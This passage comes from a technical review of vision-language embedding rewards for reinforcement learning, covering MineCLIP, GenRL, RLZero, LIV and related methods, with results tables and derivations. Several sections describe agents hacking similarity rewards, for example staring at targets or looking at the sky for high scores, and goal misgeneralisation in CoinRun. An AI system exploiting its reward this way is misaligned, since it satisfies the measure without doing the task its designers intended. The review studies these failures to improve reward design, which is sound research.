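Over these and two harder fights, Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards. But eight tasks with widely varying runs are a weak test, and the hand-written reward did much better on both sheep tasks. The benefit of training on Minecraft video is clearer. Adding a reward from the original CLIP reduced success against spiders from 47.8 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues suggest this happened because Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones.

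Four other tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean, had no true reward, so MineCLIP was used both to train the agents and to measure their success. Its labels matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 episodes of each task. This is good evidence that it is accurate on ordinary episodes, but weaker evidence that it is accurate on episodes from an agent that has learned to raise the same score.

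Stationary objects caused a different problem, because an agent looking for a portal could stare at it from a distance and collect a high P at every step. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in P since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the last P minus the first, so staring earns no extra reward. This version failed almost completely on the animal tasks, with 7.6 per cent success at milking and none at hunting cows.

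Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found a related weakness with moving animals. The released MineCLIP gave a similarly high reward whenever the named animal was in view, whether or not the agent was getting closer. Agents trained online with this reward and a success reward hunted cows successfully in 11.6 per cent of episodes, pigs in 1.5 per cent and chickens in none. Fan and colleagues reported 83.5 per cent for cows, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Jiang, Yue and colleagues used longer prompts and left out the imitation of good episodes.

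The agent tasked with hunting chickens tended to look at the sky, which apparently earned a high reward. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to YouTube narration that does not match what is on screen. The softmax may also have contributed, because it must give some description a high share even when no animal is in view.

They retrained the model on cleaner clips and used the animal's size in the picture as a rough measure of progress. When the animal was small, they sometimes labelled a matching clip as a mismatch, which lowered the score for distant animals. The success rate rose to 39.8 per cent for cows, 30.6 for pigs and 26.1 for chickens. With cleaner clips alone, the rate for chickens had been 15.3 per cent. Size doesn't help with a task such as digging a hole, because the hole doesn't exist until the agent has dug it.

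### Labelling recorded play

In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used MineCLIP offline. Their dataset held 3.4 million observations without rewards. Of these, 1 million came from undirected exploration and the rest from agents practising three tasks: hunting cows, shearing sheep and chopping trees. They scored the recordings with max(P − 1/N, 0) and trained IQL separately on each of these tasks and two more, milking cows and hunting sheep. IQL received MineCLIP's 512-number embeddings instead of raw images. It had no success reward, so the policy depended more heavily on MineCLIP than Fan and colleagues' animal-hunting agents did.

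Wang and colleagues compared this combination, MineCLIP-IQL, with their own method, which trains a policy inside a world model. Their method matched or beat MineCLIP-IQL on three of the five tasks and did worse on the other two. They plotted the success rates as learning curves from three runs and gave no final percentages.

They call MineCLIP-IQL an oracle because its reward model had already been trained on a large collection of Minecraft videos, while their own method used only a general video-language model and the offline recordings. Unlike many methods called oracles, MineCLIP-IQL had no access to the true reward, and its results are not an upper limit.

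The comparison shows that offline learning from MineCLIP labels can compete with a newer method. It cannot show how accurate the labels were, because the two methods differ in the reward, the learning algorithm and the inputs to the policy. Wang and colleagues also used the version of the reward based on the value of P at every step, including for chopping trees. Fan and colleagues preferred to reward changes in P for tasks with stationary targets, such as trees.

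### Choosing the alternatives

The description of MineCLIP-IQL includes the reward formula but not the competing prompts, although different prompts would have given the same recordings different labels. If "milk a cow" is the only alternative to "shear a sheep", almost any view of a sheep will score well. If "hunt a sheep" is added, two competing prompts mention a sheep, so the score depends more on what the agent is doing.

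Baumli and colleagues drew the alternatives from other tasks, which is convenient but leaves out descriptions of the same task left unfinished. An image of a mug standing on a table may match "lift the mug" better than "lift the ball" or "lift the book". "A mug on the table" would be a more useful alternative, but someone has to think of it. Baumli and colleagues suggested that a language model could write the alternatives, but left this for future work.

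The problem is harder for driving, because "safe driving" covers too many scenes for one description. *VLM-RL* (2024) calculates the reward from two descriptions, one of desirable driving and one of undesirable driving. From a negative description alone, such as "two cars have collided", the agent can learn what to avoid but not what to do. *DriveMind* (2025), which reviews several such rewards, notes that the softmax version works poorly in continuous driving because a match with a description does not show whether a movement is physically feasible.

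*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses 3 to 10 recordings of successful behaviour to adjust the wording of the instruction given to a vision-language reward model, so that the model produces fewer false positives but still rewards real successes. The model needs no further training. The resulting rewards outperformed those of existing methods on a range of simulated robot tasks and also worked on a real robot.

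A designer can try another list of competing descriptions for a softmax reward on an offline dataset with little compute, by reusing the stored frame embeddings. A designer who has labelled some recordings as successes or failures can therefore compare the precision and recall of several lists before training a policy.

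## Image and video embeddings compared on the same unlabelled data

A similarity reward depends on the encoder that scores the pictures as well as on the competing descriptions. A fixed dataset is good for comparing encoders because each one scores the same frames. In GenRL, Mazzaglia and colleagues trained the same algorithms on SigLIP's cosines for single frames (the image reward) and on InternVideo2's cosines for eight-frame clips (the video reward).

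### The recordings and the instructions

The recordings come from four simulated bodies and a kitchen. Walker is a torso on two legs, Stickman adds arms and a head, Cheetah is a two-legged runner seen from the side, and Quadruped has four legs. In the kitchen, a robot arm can open a microwave, slide a cabinet door, switch on a light or turn on a burner. Each of the five datasets holds between 1.8 and 3.6 million observations. Roughly a million of these come from an agent that explored without a task. The rest come from agents learning particular tasks, so they include early failures as well as skilled behaviour. The recordings are public as *Datasets for GenRL*.

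The encoders are biased towards human actions, so Mazzaglia and colleagues tuned the wording of some instructions for InternVideo2. For the four-legged robot, the instruction for running became "spider running fast", and for Walker and Stickman, the instruction for sitting on the knees became "praying". Most of the changes also helped SigLIP, but the tuning may still have favoured the video reward.

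### Fourteen practised tasks

The main test covers 14 tasks that agents had practised in the recordings. Three involve standing, seven involve walking or running, and four take place in a kitchen. Scores come from the simulators' own rewards, rescaled so that 0 matches a random agent and 1 matches an expert. Each result is the average of ten training runs. The table's last column gives the overall average, and the other columns give the average of the published scores for each type of task. WM-CLIP and GenRL, explained later, train their policies inside a world model.

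| Algorithm and reward | Standing | Walking and running | Kitchen | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, image | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| IQL, video | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| TD3+BC, image | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| TD3+BC, video | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| TD3, image | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| TD3, video | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| WM-CLIP, image | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
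| WM-CLIP, video | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GenRL, video | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The video reward raised TD3's average from 0.23 to 0.41, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from walking and running. It more than doubled the average for WM-CLIP. IQL and TD3+BC did no better with video, even on the moving tasks.

The size of the cosines may explain why. Mazzaglia and colleagues used raw cosines as the reward, which can push both algorithms towards copying the data. A policy that mostly copies a mixture of exploring, standing and running would get middling scores with either encoder, as IQL did. Rerunning both algorithms with rescaled cosines would test this.

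TD3 has no term that encourages it to copy the actions in the dataset, and it usually does poorly on fixed datasets. Here the exploring agents had tried many different actions in similar states, which probably left fewer untried actions whose value TD3 could overestimate.

### What a single frame leaves out

As with the running humanoid, a reward computed from one frame cannot measure speed. A picture of Walker in mid-stride could come from a sprint, a slow walk, a walk backwards or a frozen pose. If rewards are not discounted, the total image reward for an episode does not depend on the order of its frames, so a run played backwards gets the same total as the original. The IQL, TD3+BC and TD3 policies received the three latest frames, so they had information about speed that the image reward lacked.

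The effect is clear in Walker. With the image reward, TD3 scored 0.93 for standing but only 0.14 for walking and 0.09 for running. The video reward raised these scores to 1.01, 0.88 and 0.35. Quadruped, however, walked and ran hardly any better with the video reward.

In the kitchen tasks, WM-CLIP scored 0.03 with SigLIP's image embeddings and 0.71 with InternVideo2's video embeddings. The lack of speed information in a single image cannot explain this gap, because one frame can show that a microwave is open. SigLIP and InternVideo2 also differ in training data and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several frames. A cleaner test would compare InternVideo2's results on real clips with its results on eight copies of a single frame.

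A video embedding may not record which way something is moving, even when its eight frames show the movement. In *Reversed in Time*, Du, Liu and Jin (2024) collected clips that also make sense in reverse, such as someone opening a laptop. They tested whether InternVideo2 could match a description to the original clip rather than its reversed copy. It was right 50.0 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. With no reversed copies in the collection, it found the right clip among a thousand in 91 per cent of cases.

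Mazzaglia and colleagues ran into the same limit. They accepted both forward and backward flips as correct because the encoder did not reliably distinguish them. Agents still learned to run forwards, perhaps partly because the recordings showed other agents practising this.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an embedding model built from a generative vision-language model. It chose correctly between a clip and its reversed copy 62.8 per cent of the time. The average distance between embeddings was 0.67 for the two descriptions but only 0.29 for the two clips, whose average cosine similarity was 0.95. Extra training with reversed clips raised accuracy to 72 per cent without making ordinary retrieval worse. An agent rewarded by such a model could still earn nearly as much for closing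 a drawer as for opening it.

### WM-CLIP: the same reward in a world model

A world model learns from recordings to predict what follows an action. GenRL's world model, which needs no rewards or captions, compresses each frame into a short code called a latent state. It predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and a running memory of earlier steps, and it can decode a latent state back into an image.

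WM-CLIP, which Mazzaglia and colleagues built as a baseline, adds a small network to the world model. The network takes a latent state and the memory and learns to predict the embedding that SigLIP or InternVideo2 gave the corresponding frames. These experiments did not use CLIP, despite the baseline's name. The policy acts inside the world model, and its reward at each simulated step is the cosine between the predicted embedding and the instruction's embedding.

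The reward is therefore nearly the same as for TD3, but the policy can try actions that are not in the data and learn from their predicted consequences. This can correct an overestimate of an action's value much as a real trial would, as long as the world model predicts accurately. With the image reward, switching from TD3 to WM-CLIP raised the standing score from 0.55 to 0.90 but the walking and running score only from 0.14 to 0.20, because the image reward still lacked information about speed.

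### GenRL: comparing states with states

GenRL translates in the opposite direction. WM-CLIP turns simulated states into embeddings and compares them with the instruction, while GenRL turns the instruction into a sequence of latent states for the policy to match. The steps are:

1. Train the world model on the recordings.
2. Train a network called the connector, which takes the InternVideo2 embedding of a recorded clip and reproduces the latent states of its frames.
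3. Train a network called the aligner. Add random noise to the embeddings of recorded clips, and teach the aligner to recover the originals.
4. Embed the instruction and pass the result through the aligner and then the connector. This gives a target sequence of latent states.
5. Train the policy inside the world model. The reward at each step is the cosine between the simulated state and the matching target state, after both have passed through the first layer of the decoder.

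The aligner is needed because the connector learns only from video embeddings, while the instruction's embedding lies on the other side of the modality gap. There are no captioned recordings to teach a network to cross the gap, so the aligner learns to map video embeddings with added noise back to the originals. Suppose a clip of a standing robot has the embedding (0.96, 0.168, 0.224) and the sentence "the robot is standing" has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is 1.2 away. If the noise sometimes moves clip embeddings that far, the aligner learns to map points like the sentence's embedding to points like the clip's.

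The aligner minimises squared error, so its ideal output is a weighted average of the clips that could have produced the noisy point. If an instruction describes behaviour that no recording contains, the aligner may therefore map it to behaviour that the recordings do contain, or to a blend of several behaviours.

In a separate test across the five settings, GenRL scored 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it. When Mazzaglia and colleagues also passed the instruction through the aligner before computing the ordinary video reward, the average score hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.42 for TD3 and from 0.67 to 0.68 for WM-CLIP. The modality gap thus greatly lowered performance when a text embedding replaced a video embedding as the input to another network, but it did little harm to the cosine reward, probably because it shifts most of the cosines by a similar amount.

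The target sequence and the simulated trajectory also have to be aligned in time. If the instruction is to run, the target sequence may start in mid-stride while the simulated robot is still on the floor. GenRL slides the first eight target states along the simulated trajectory to find where they match best. It compares every simulated state before that point with the first target state, then compares the two sequences step by step.

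A designer can decode GenRL's target into images and inspect it before training a policy, which a plain cosine reward does not allow. If the images show the wrong behaviour, the designer can rewrite the instruction. GenRL's targets often move slightly even when the instruction describes something still. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest this is why GenRL sometimes did worse on kitchen tasks, such as the burner, where it scored 0.62 against 0.78 for WM-CLIP with video. Cluttered scenes are also hard for the world model. In Minecraft, the decoded targets showed the right kind of landscape but were too blurred to guide precise actions such as attacking a zombie.

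GenRL also did much better than IQL, TD3+BC and TD3 on tasks that the recorded agents had not deliberately practised, such as headstands and lunges. However, its success depends on what the recordings cover. When told to open a kitchen cabinet that had probably never been opened in the recordings, the arm could reach the cabinet but did not open it. GenRL also requires training a world model first, which takes about five days. Each policy then takes less than five hours, compared with about seven for IQL, TD3+BC or TD3. Mazzaglia and colleagues estimate that GenRL saves time overall only after more than 60 training runs.

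GenRL moved the cosine into the latent space, but its agents could still hack the reward. Wang and colleagues later tested a version of GenRL that replaced the cosine with a learned estimate of how far in time a state is from the target.

### One planner, four embedding spaces

The GenRL benchmark changes the encoder and then trains a policy, so a low score can come from the encoder or the policy training. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a test without policy training. Like WM-CLIP, their system learns from uncaptioned recordings to predict future video in a form that can be compared with an instruction. It then uses this comparison to choose between candidate movements.

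In their simulated test, a table holds four cubes and three printed pictures. The instruction names a cube and a destination in words that require general knowledge, for example about animals or landmarks. Every 20 steps, the planner considers 12 recorded movements and follows the one whose predicted video has the highest cosine with the instruction. The scale of the cosines does not matter because the planner only ranks the candidates. It completed 87 per cent of 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions.

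Li and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true future video of each movement so that only the embedding model varied in the test.

| Embedding model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding-9B | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 33% |
| Perception Encoder | 0% |

Choosing one of the 12 movements at random would complete about 8 per cent. Perception Encoder is a CLIP-style contrastive model from the same family as the encoder that Ateş and colleagues used for picking up a cube. It may have failed partly because Li and colleagues combined the instruction and the current camera image into one query embedding, which a model with separate text and image encoders is not built to handle.

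The difference between the two Qwen models is easier to interpret and supports the view that larger encoders give better rewards. But picking the best of 12 competent movements is a less demanding test than training a policy, because the planner can only choose from the candidates it receives, while a policy can learn any behaviour that has a mistakenly high cosine similarity.

### RLZero: imitating a generated video

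*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid reward hacking by giving the policy a sequence to imitate instead of a similarity score to maximise. It uses a generator built like GenRL's to turn the instruction into a short video of the simulated robot. For each generated frame and the frames just before it, RLZero searches the recordings for the sequence with the highest cosine similarity between SigLIP embeddings, and retrieves the states (joint positions and speeds) stored with that sequence. This search compares images with images, so it avoids the modality gap. A policy trained in advance on the same recordings then imitates the retrieved states.

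That policy, π_z, does nearly as well as possible for any reward of the form φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is a list of numbers, learned in training, that describes the state s. To choose the vector z, RLZero uses the reward ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), where ρ_E(s) is how often a state occurs in the retrieved sequence and ρ(s) is how often it occurs in the recordings. A state therefore scores highly if it is common in the sequence and rare in the recordings. The formula for z averages φ(s) × ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) over the recordings. This average weights each state by ρ(s), which cancels the denominator, so z is the plain average of φ over the retrieved sequence. RLZero takes about 25 seconds to compute a policy for a new instruction, while GenRL needs three to five hours of training.

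Sikchi and colleagues argue that a reward can be hacked, whereas imitation has a unique solution. This is true of matching the two distributions exactly, but the shortcut only maximises the ratio, so a policy could in principle score well by staying in the one state where the ratio is highest. The search also sometimes matched the background instead of the robot, or confused Walker's head with its legs, which look much alike. A designer can at least see these errors by inspecting the generated video and the retrieved frames.

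The recordings came mostly from undirected exploration, with five million steps each for Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped and ten million for Stickman. Stickman also had about two million steps from agents practising tasks. Sikchi and colleagues wrote 25 instructions, such as "do lunges", "cartwheel" and "strut like a horse", and trained TD3 and IQL on image and video rewards. No true reward exists for these instructions, so they used GPT-4o, a generative vision-language model from OpenAI, to judge the results. They gave it an instruction and frames from two videos, and it chose the video that fitted the instruction better. One of the two videos always showed a TD3 policy trained on the image reward.

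| Method | Wins against TD3 with image reward | Match to RLZero's retrieved frames | Video-text cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLZero | 83.2% | 295 | 0.933 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | 246 | – |
| IQL, image | 51.2% | 149 | 0.926 |
| IQL, video | 44.8% | 119 | 0.936 |
| TD3, video | 40.0% | 88 | 0.927 |
| TD3, image | – | 115 | 0.908 |

With five policies per instruction, each win rate is based on 125 comparisons. RLZero won 104 and GenRL won 96, a difference small enough to be chance, and the judge never compared the two directly. The second measure, the match to retrieved frames, favours RLZero because RLZero's policy is chosen to maximise the same quantity. It is the sum of the ratio ρ_E/ρ along each policy's trajectory, with ρ_E taken from the frames that RLZero generated and retrieved.

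The generated video seems to help. Sikchi and colleagues also trained a network to map the instruction's embedding directly to z. On the seven Walker instructions, this version won 65.7 per cent of its comparisons, while the full method won 91.4 per cent.

The video reward did no better than the image reward here, although it had clearly helped TD3 in the GenRL benchmark. Many of the new instructions describe poses, such as lying down or holding a plank, where speed matters little. Sikchi and colleagues also gave SigLIP three consecutive frames, so their image reward covered more than one moment. The exploratory recordings probably also contained less skilled walking and running.

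The cosines in the last column come from InternVideo2, the same model that supplied the video reward. IQL trained on that reward had the highest average cosine but lost more than half of its comparisons. For the Cheetah instruction "stand in place like a dog", its policies averaged 0.98 and lost all five comparisons, while RLZero's averaged 0.97 and won three. Sikchi and colleagues found that the cosine was often higher even for behaviour that differed greatly from the instruction, which they call a limitation of using it for evaluation.

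## Embeddings trained to track progress: LIV and labelled demonstrations

A similarity reward is most useful if it rises as the task advances, so that every useful step is rewarded. CLIP's training does not guarantee this, because it only requires a picture to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. When a robot opens a microwave, every frame can match "open the microwave" better than captions about dogs and beaches, whether the door is shut, ajar or wide open. The training therefore does little to make the cosine similarity rise as the door opens, and an arm passing in front of the door may change the similarity more than the door's movement does.

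Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted scores from three models over expert episodes of simulated robot tasks: CLIP, the video-text model InternVideo, and R3M, an encoder trained on first-person videos to give later frames higher scores. All three were very noisy and did not rise smoothly, although R3M's scores followed progress best. An algorithm that learns values can in principle accept a dip in the reward to reach higher rewards later, but one that looks only a few steps ahead will avoid the dip.

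### Learning from the order of frames

Videos of people completing tasks show progress, because later frames are usually closer to the goal. In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained an image encoder so that the similarity between a frame and the video's last frame acts as a value function. Each step before the goal has a reward of −1, so a frame's value is minus the discounted number of steps left. The method works on ordinary video because it doesn't need recorded actions.

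Let S(o, g) be the similarity between a frame o and the goal frame g, let o₁ be the opening frame of a clip, and let o′ be the frame after o. Training minimises

(1 − γ) × average of [−S(o₁, g)] + log of the average of exp(S(o, g) + 1 − γS(o′, g)).

The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. The second penalises any frame whose similarity to the goal is higher than −1 + γS(o′, g), the value it should have when o′ is the next frame. The steps in between therefore limit how close the opening frame can get to the goal, which spreads the frames out in order.

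VIP's goals are images, and *LIV* (Language-Image Value learning; Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to text. LIV keeps VIP's time-based loss and adds CLIP's contrastive loss, which pulls the last frame of each video towards the video's written description and pushes the last frames of other videos away from it. The description ends up near the last frame, so a frame's similarity to the text should rise along with its similarity to the last frame. Ma, Liang and colleagues also applied the time-based loss with the text as the goal in the main training run, but not when adapting the model to robot data.

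If a video consists of one frame repeated, the time-based loss with a text goal equals the contrastive loss plus 1, because o and o′ are the same and the exponent S + 1 − γS becomes 1 + (1 − γ)S. Ma, Liang and colleagues therefore concluded that the two parts of LIV should have equal weight, and equal weights worked in all their tests without tuning.

LIV sets S to the cosine divided by 1 − γ, because values can be as low as −1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98, S is 50 times the cosine. Suppose the last frame has a cosine of 1 with the goal and every earlier frame has exactly the value the loss trains it towards. The cosine k steps before the end is then 2 × 0.98ᵏ − 1, which is 0.96 at one step, 0.63 at ten and about 0 at 34, though real curves are less regular.

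Ma, Liang and colleagues made LIV by further training a CLIP model on EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of first-person videos of people working in their kitchens. The dataset has 90,000 clips, 20 million frames and 20,000 different descriptions, but no robots. On new robot videos, LIV's similarity often rose as the task advanced, while CLIP's was much noisier. In one video, LIV's similarity dipped when the robot lifted a hat needlessly high before putting it on a bottle. The curves were less smooth for sentences than for goal images, and on some videos the similarity to the sentence did not follow progress at all.

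### LIV on robots

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested LIV's embeddings as inputs to a policy on a real robot. A robot arm had to put a toy apple, pear or pineapple into a tray or one of two pots. They recorded 100 human-controlled demonstrations for each of the nine combinations and trained policies by behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning does not use rewards, so the experiment did not test LIV's reward. The policy with LIV embeddings succeeded more often than those with CLIP, VIP or R3M embeddings. When the robot had to make three placements in a row, the LIV policy completed at least two in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the R3M policy.

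The reward was tested in two simulated settings, where a planner searched for the action sequence with the highest score. In the kitchen, the planner tried sequences in the simulator, after a fixed movement had brought the arm close to the right object. On a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, it used a network that predicts video instead. Adapting the encoders to each setting took 250 successful demonstrations for the kitchen and 50,000 episodes of random actions for the table, each with a description of what had happened.

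| Reward model | Kitchen | Table |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| CLIP, adapted with the contrastive loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, adapted with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV, adapted with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the gain came from adapting the encoder to the setting. Without adaptation, LIV's reward was almost useless in the kitchen, where success was 1.3 per cent with the right instruction and 1.0 per cent with a random sentence. After adaptation, a random sentence reduced success from 20 per cent to zero, so the reward depended on the instruction. R3M failed this check, with 8.8 per cent success for the right instruction and 12.1 per cent for a random sentence, because its score goes up with almost any visible change.

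The planners scored each sequence by its last frame only, so the table shows whether a reward model can recognise a good outcome but hardly tests whether the reward rises steadily on the way there. More search on the table task raised adapted LIV's score from 55.2 to 57.8 per cent but lowered unadapted CLIP's from 18.2 to 14.7, which suggests that a stronger search finds more of CLIP's false positives. Training a policy to maximise LIV's reward, as was done for the robots that opened the wrong drawer, is a still stronger search. *FuRL* (2024), which applied such rewards in online training, calls them "fuzzy" and adjusts LIV's embeddings during learning. The reward is then generally higher near the goal.

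A designer with a fixed dataset can adapt LIV in the same way if the recordings have captions. If they don't, as in the GenRL benchmark, only the image part of the loss can be used, and it does not improve the match between frames and sentences.

### Comparing a change in the image with a change in the text

Another way to measure progress is to compare the change in the picture with the change the instruction describes. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called ZeST. The method subtracts the first frame's embedding from the current frame's, subtracts a starting state's embedding from the goal's, and takes the cosine similarity between the two differences.

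Adeniji and colleagues used a version of ZeST with text goals in their own method, LAMP. Let s be the embedding of the current frame, s₀ that of the first frame, x that of the instruction and x₀ that of its opposite, such as "close the microwave" for "open the microwave". The reward is the dot product

(s − s₀) · (x − x₀) = (s·x − s·x₀) − (s₀·x − s₀·x₀).

The right-hand side is how much better the current frame fits the instruction than the opposite instruction, minus the same quantity for the first frame. Suppose the first frame scores 0.25 for "open" and 0.27 for "close", and a later frame scores 0.28 and 0.24. The reward is then 0.04 − (−0.02) = 0.06, twice the 0.03 rise in similarity to "open" alone. A change in lighting that raised both scores equally would not affect the reward.

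In the expansion, the part with s₀ is the same throughout an episode, so it cannot change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. Subtracting the opposite instruction can change the best policy, because it removes whatever the two sentences have in common, such as the presence of a microwave.

The cosine version ignores how far the embedding has moved, so a door that is a tenth of the way open can score as high as a fully open one if the embedding has moved in the right direction. Early in an episode, when the image has barely changed, the direction of this movement may be mostly noise.

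ZeST worked badly with text. Cui and colleagues ranked recorded frames from six simulated kitchen tasks by their ZeST score and checked how many of the top 25 showed the goal. With CLIP, 60.7 per cent did when the goal was specified by images from the internet, but only 9.8 per cent did when it was specified by text, slightly below the 11.4 per cent expected from random choice. The difference between the embeddings of two short sentences apparently did not point in the same direction as the difference between the embeddings of two images.

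LAMP uses such scores only for pretraining. It trains an agent online on many different instructions, weighting a novelty reward at 0.9 and the language reward at 0.1, and then trains it further on a hand-written reward. Its main version uses R3M's score. Pretraining with ZeST also worked reasonably well for picking up a cup, but this shows only that the reward can guide exploration.

An encoder can also learn to represent instructions as directions in embedding space. In *DecisionNCE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) picked two frames at random from each EPIC-KITCHENS clip and trained the encoder so that the change between the frames' embeddings matched the clip's description better than other descriptions. In the simulated kitchen, without any robot data, planning with the resulting reward succeeded in 12.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 5.4 per cent for LIV and 1.6 per cent for CLIP.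 A variant trained on the gain in similarity to the text reached 10.1 per cent.

### The gain from one step to the next

VIP and LIV also use a gain as their reward, namely the similarity after a step minus the similarity before it. Let Φ be the similarity between a frame and the instruction, with the values Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on over an episode. If the episode never ends, the discounted sum of the gains is

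(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(Φ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Φ₁ appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ₁. Φ₂ appears with weights γ and −γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ)Φ₂. Collecting all the terms gives

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

The second bracket is the return from the plain similarity reward. Since the policy does not affect Φ₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the gain and the plain similarity rank all policies in the same order. A policy that reaches false positives therefore ranks just as high under either reward.

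A small change to the formula removes the task altogether. If the reward is γΦ(next) − Φ(now), the sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ₀. Every policy gets the same total, so this reward alone cannot make one policy better than another. It is useful only as an addition to another reward. Ng and colleagues introduced such additions in 1999 as potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

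Ma, Sodhani and colleagues point out that the gain contains both parts:

Φ(next) − Φ(now) = (1 − γ)Φ(next) + (γΦ(next) − Φ(now)).

The first part defines the task, and the second is shaping. At γ = 0.99, the first part, which determines how policies rank, is only a hundredth of the plain similarity reward.

If episodes end, the last similarity keeps its full weight because no later term subtracts from it. Without discounting, the total reward is the last similarity minus the first, as in the version of MineCLIP that rewarded changes in probability. This helps with the robot that earned more by staying on the floor when standing up ended the episode. If the reward is the gain in similarity, the robot earns 0 for lying still and 0.112 for standing up, with no constant to choose.

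Using gains as rewards changes the scale of Q, which matters for offline algorithms. Q(s, a) becomes (1 − γ) times its value under the plain similarity reward, minus Φ(now). Φ(now) is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out of IQL's advantage, but the factor 1 − γ remains. At γ = 0.99, all advantages are a hundred times smaller, so the designer has to multiply the rewards or β by 100 to compensate. LIV's scaling does this automatically if the policy is trained with the same γ, because it divides the cosine by 1 − γ. In TD3+BC, using gains increases the weight of Q relative to copying, as subtracting a constant from the cosines does.

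Using gains is different from using plain similarities when a method looks at single steps. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained a real robot arm offline to copy recorded actions, weighting each action by exp(τ × gain), where τ sets how much the gain matters. They had about 20 demonstrations per task and used goal images, not text.

| Task | Weighted by gain | Plain behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
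| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% |
| Place a toy melon | 60% | 10% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the improvement is large on all four tasks. The weights emphasise important moments, such as gripping the edge of the towel. If they were based on the plain similarity, the highest weights would go to whatever the robot did near the end. But the method doesn't learn values, so it gives little weight to a necessary step that temporarily lowers the similarity, such as moving the arm in front of the object.

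### Demonstrations labelled with CLIP

A reward computed from embeddings can also serve as an input to the policy. A return-conditioned policy receives the recent observations and the return it should collect from then on, and predicts the action taken in recordings with that return. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) built such a policy, called the adaptive return-conditioned policy, using CLIP to compute the returns.

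The training data are expert demonstrations in which every frame is labelled with its cosine to the instruction. The return at each step is the undiscounted sum of the cosines from that step to the end of the demonstration. A demonstration of 100 frames with an average cosine of 0.25 starts with a return of 25, which falls to about 15 after 40 frames. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict the expert's next action from the latest observations, returns and actions. It also learns to predict the return.

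At test time there is no demonstration from which to compute a return, so Kim and colleagues start from a target, which in their game experiments was the 90th percentile of the returns in the demonstrations. After each step, CLIP scores the new frame and the system subtracts the score from the target. The instruction affects the policy only through this updated target, whereas most instruction-following systems give the policy the same text embedding at every step.

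The target return is better understood as a signal of how far the task has advanced than as a measure of how good the behaviour should be. If the cosine similarities vary little, a demonstration twice as long has about twice the return, so a target at the 90th percentile probably reflects length more than quality. All the demonstrations come from an expert anyway.

### When the coin moves

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent has to collect a coin. In the 500 training demonstrations, the coin was always at the far right of the level. An imitator can therefore learn either to collect the coin or to run to the right, since both goals fit the demonstrations. Pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation is called goal misgeneralisation. Kim and colleagues tested for it by placing the coin at random in new levels, with the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin."

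Their policy did better than InstructRL, a similar policy that received the instruction as a text embedding. They then adapted CLIP to the game by training small added layers on the demonstrations with two losses. One was VIP's time-based loss, with the instruction in place of the goal frame. The other was a loss for predicting the expert's action from the embeddings of two successive frames and the instruction, which encourages the encoder to ignore backgrounds and other details that the agent does not affect. The scores below are success rates divided by the success rate of an expert agent trained in the same kind of level.

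| Adaptation of CLIP | Training levels | New levels, coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Action prediction | 89.2% | 67.3% |
| Time-based loss | 90.3% | 70.4% |
| Both | 90.3% | 72.4% |

The adaptation made almost no difference on the training levels but added nine points when the coin moved. The gain from both losses together is clearly larger than the variation between the three training runs, but the two points that action prediction adds to the time-based loss could be due to that variation.

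Adaptation might not have helped, because in every demonstration approaching the coin also meant approaching the right-hand end of the level. A loss based on time could therefore have taught CLIP to reward running to the right. CLIP's earlier training on captions probably kept the reward tied to the coin. A smaller encoder trained from scratch with the same two losses scored only 62.5 per cent with the coin moved and 77.1 per cent on the training levels.

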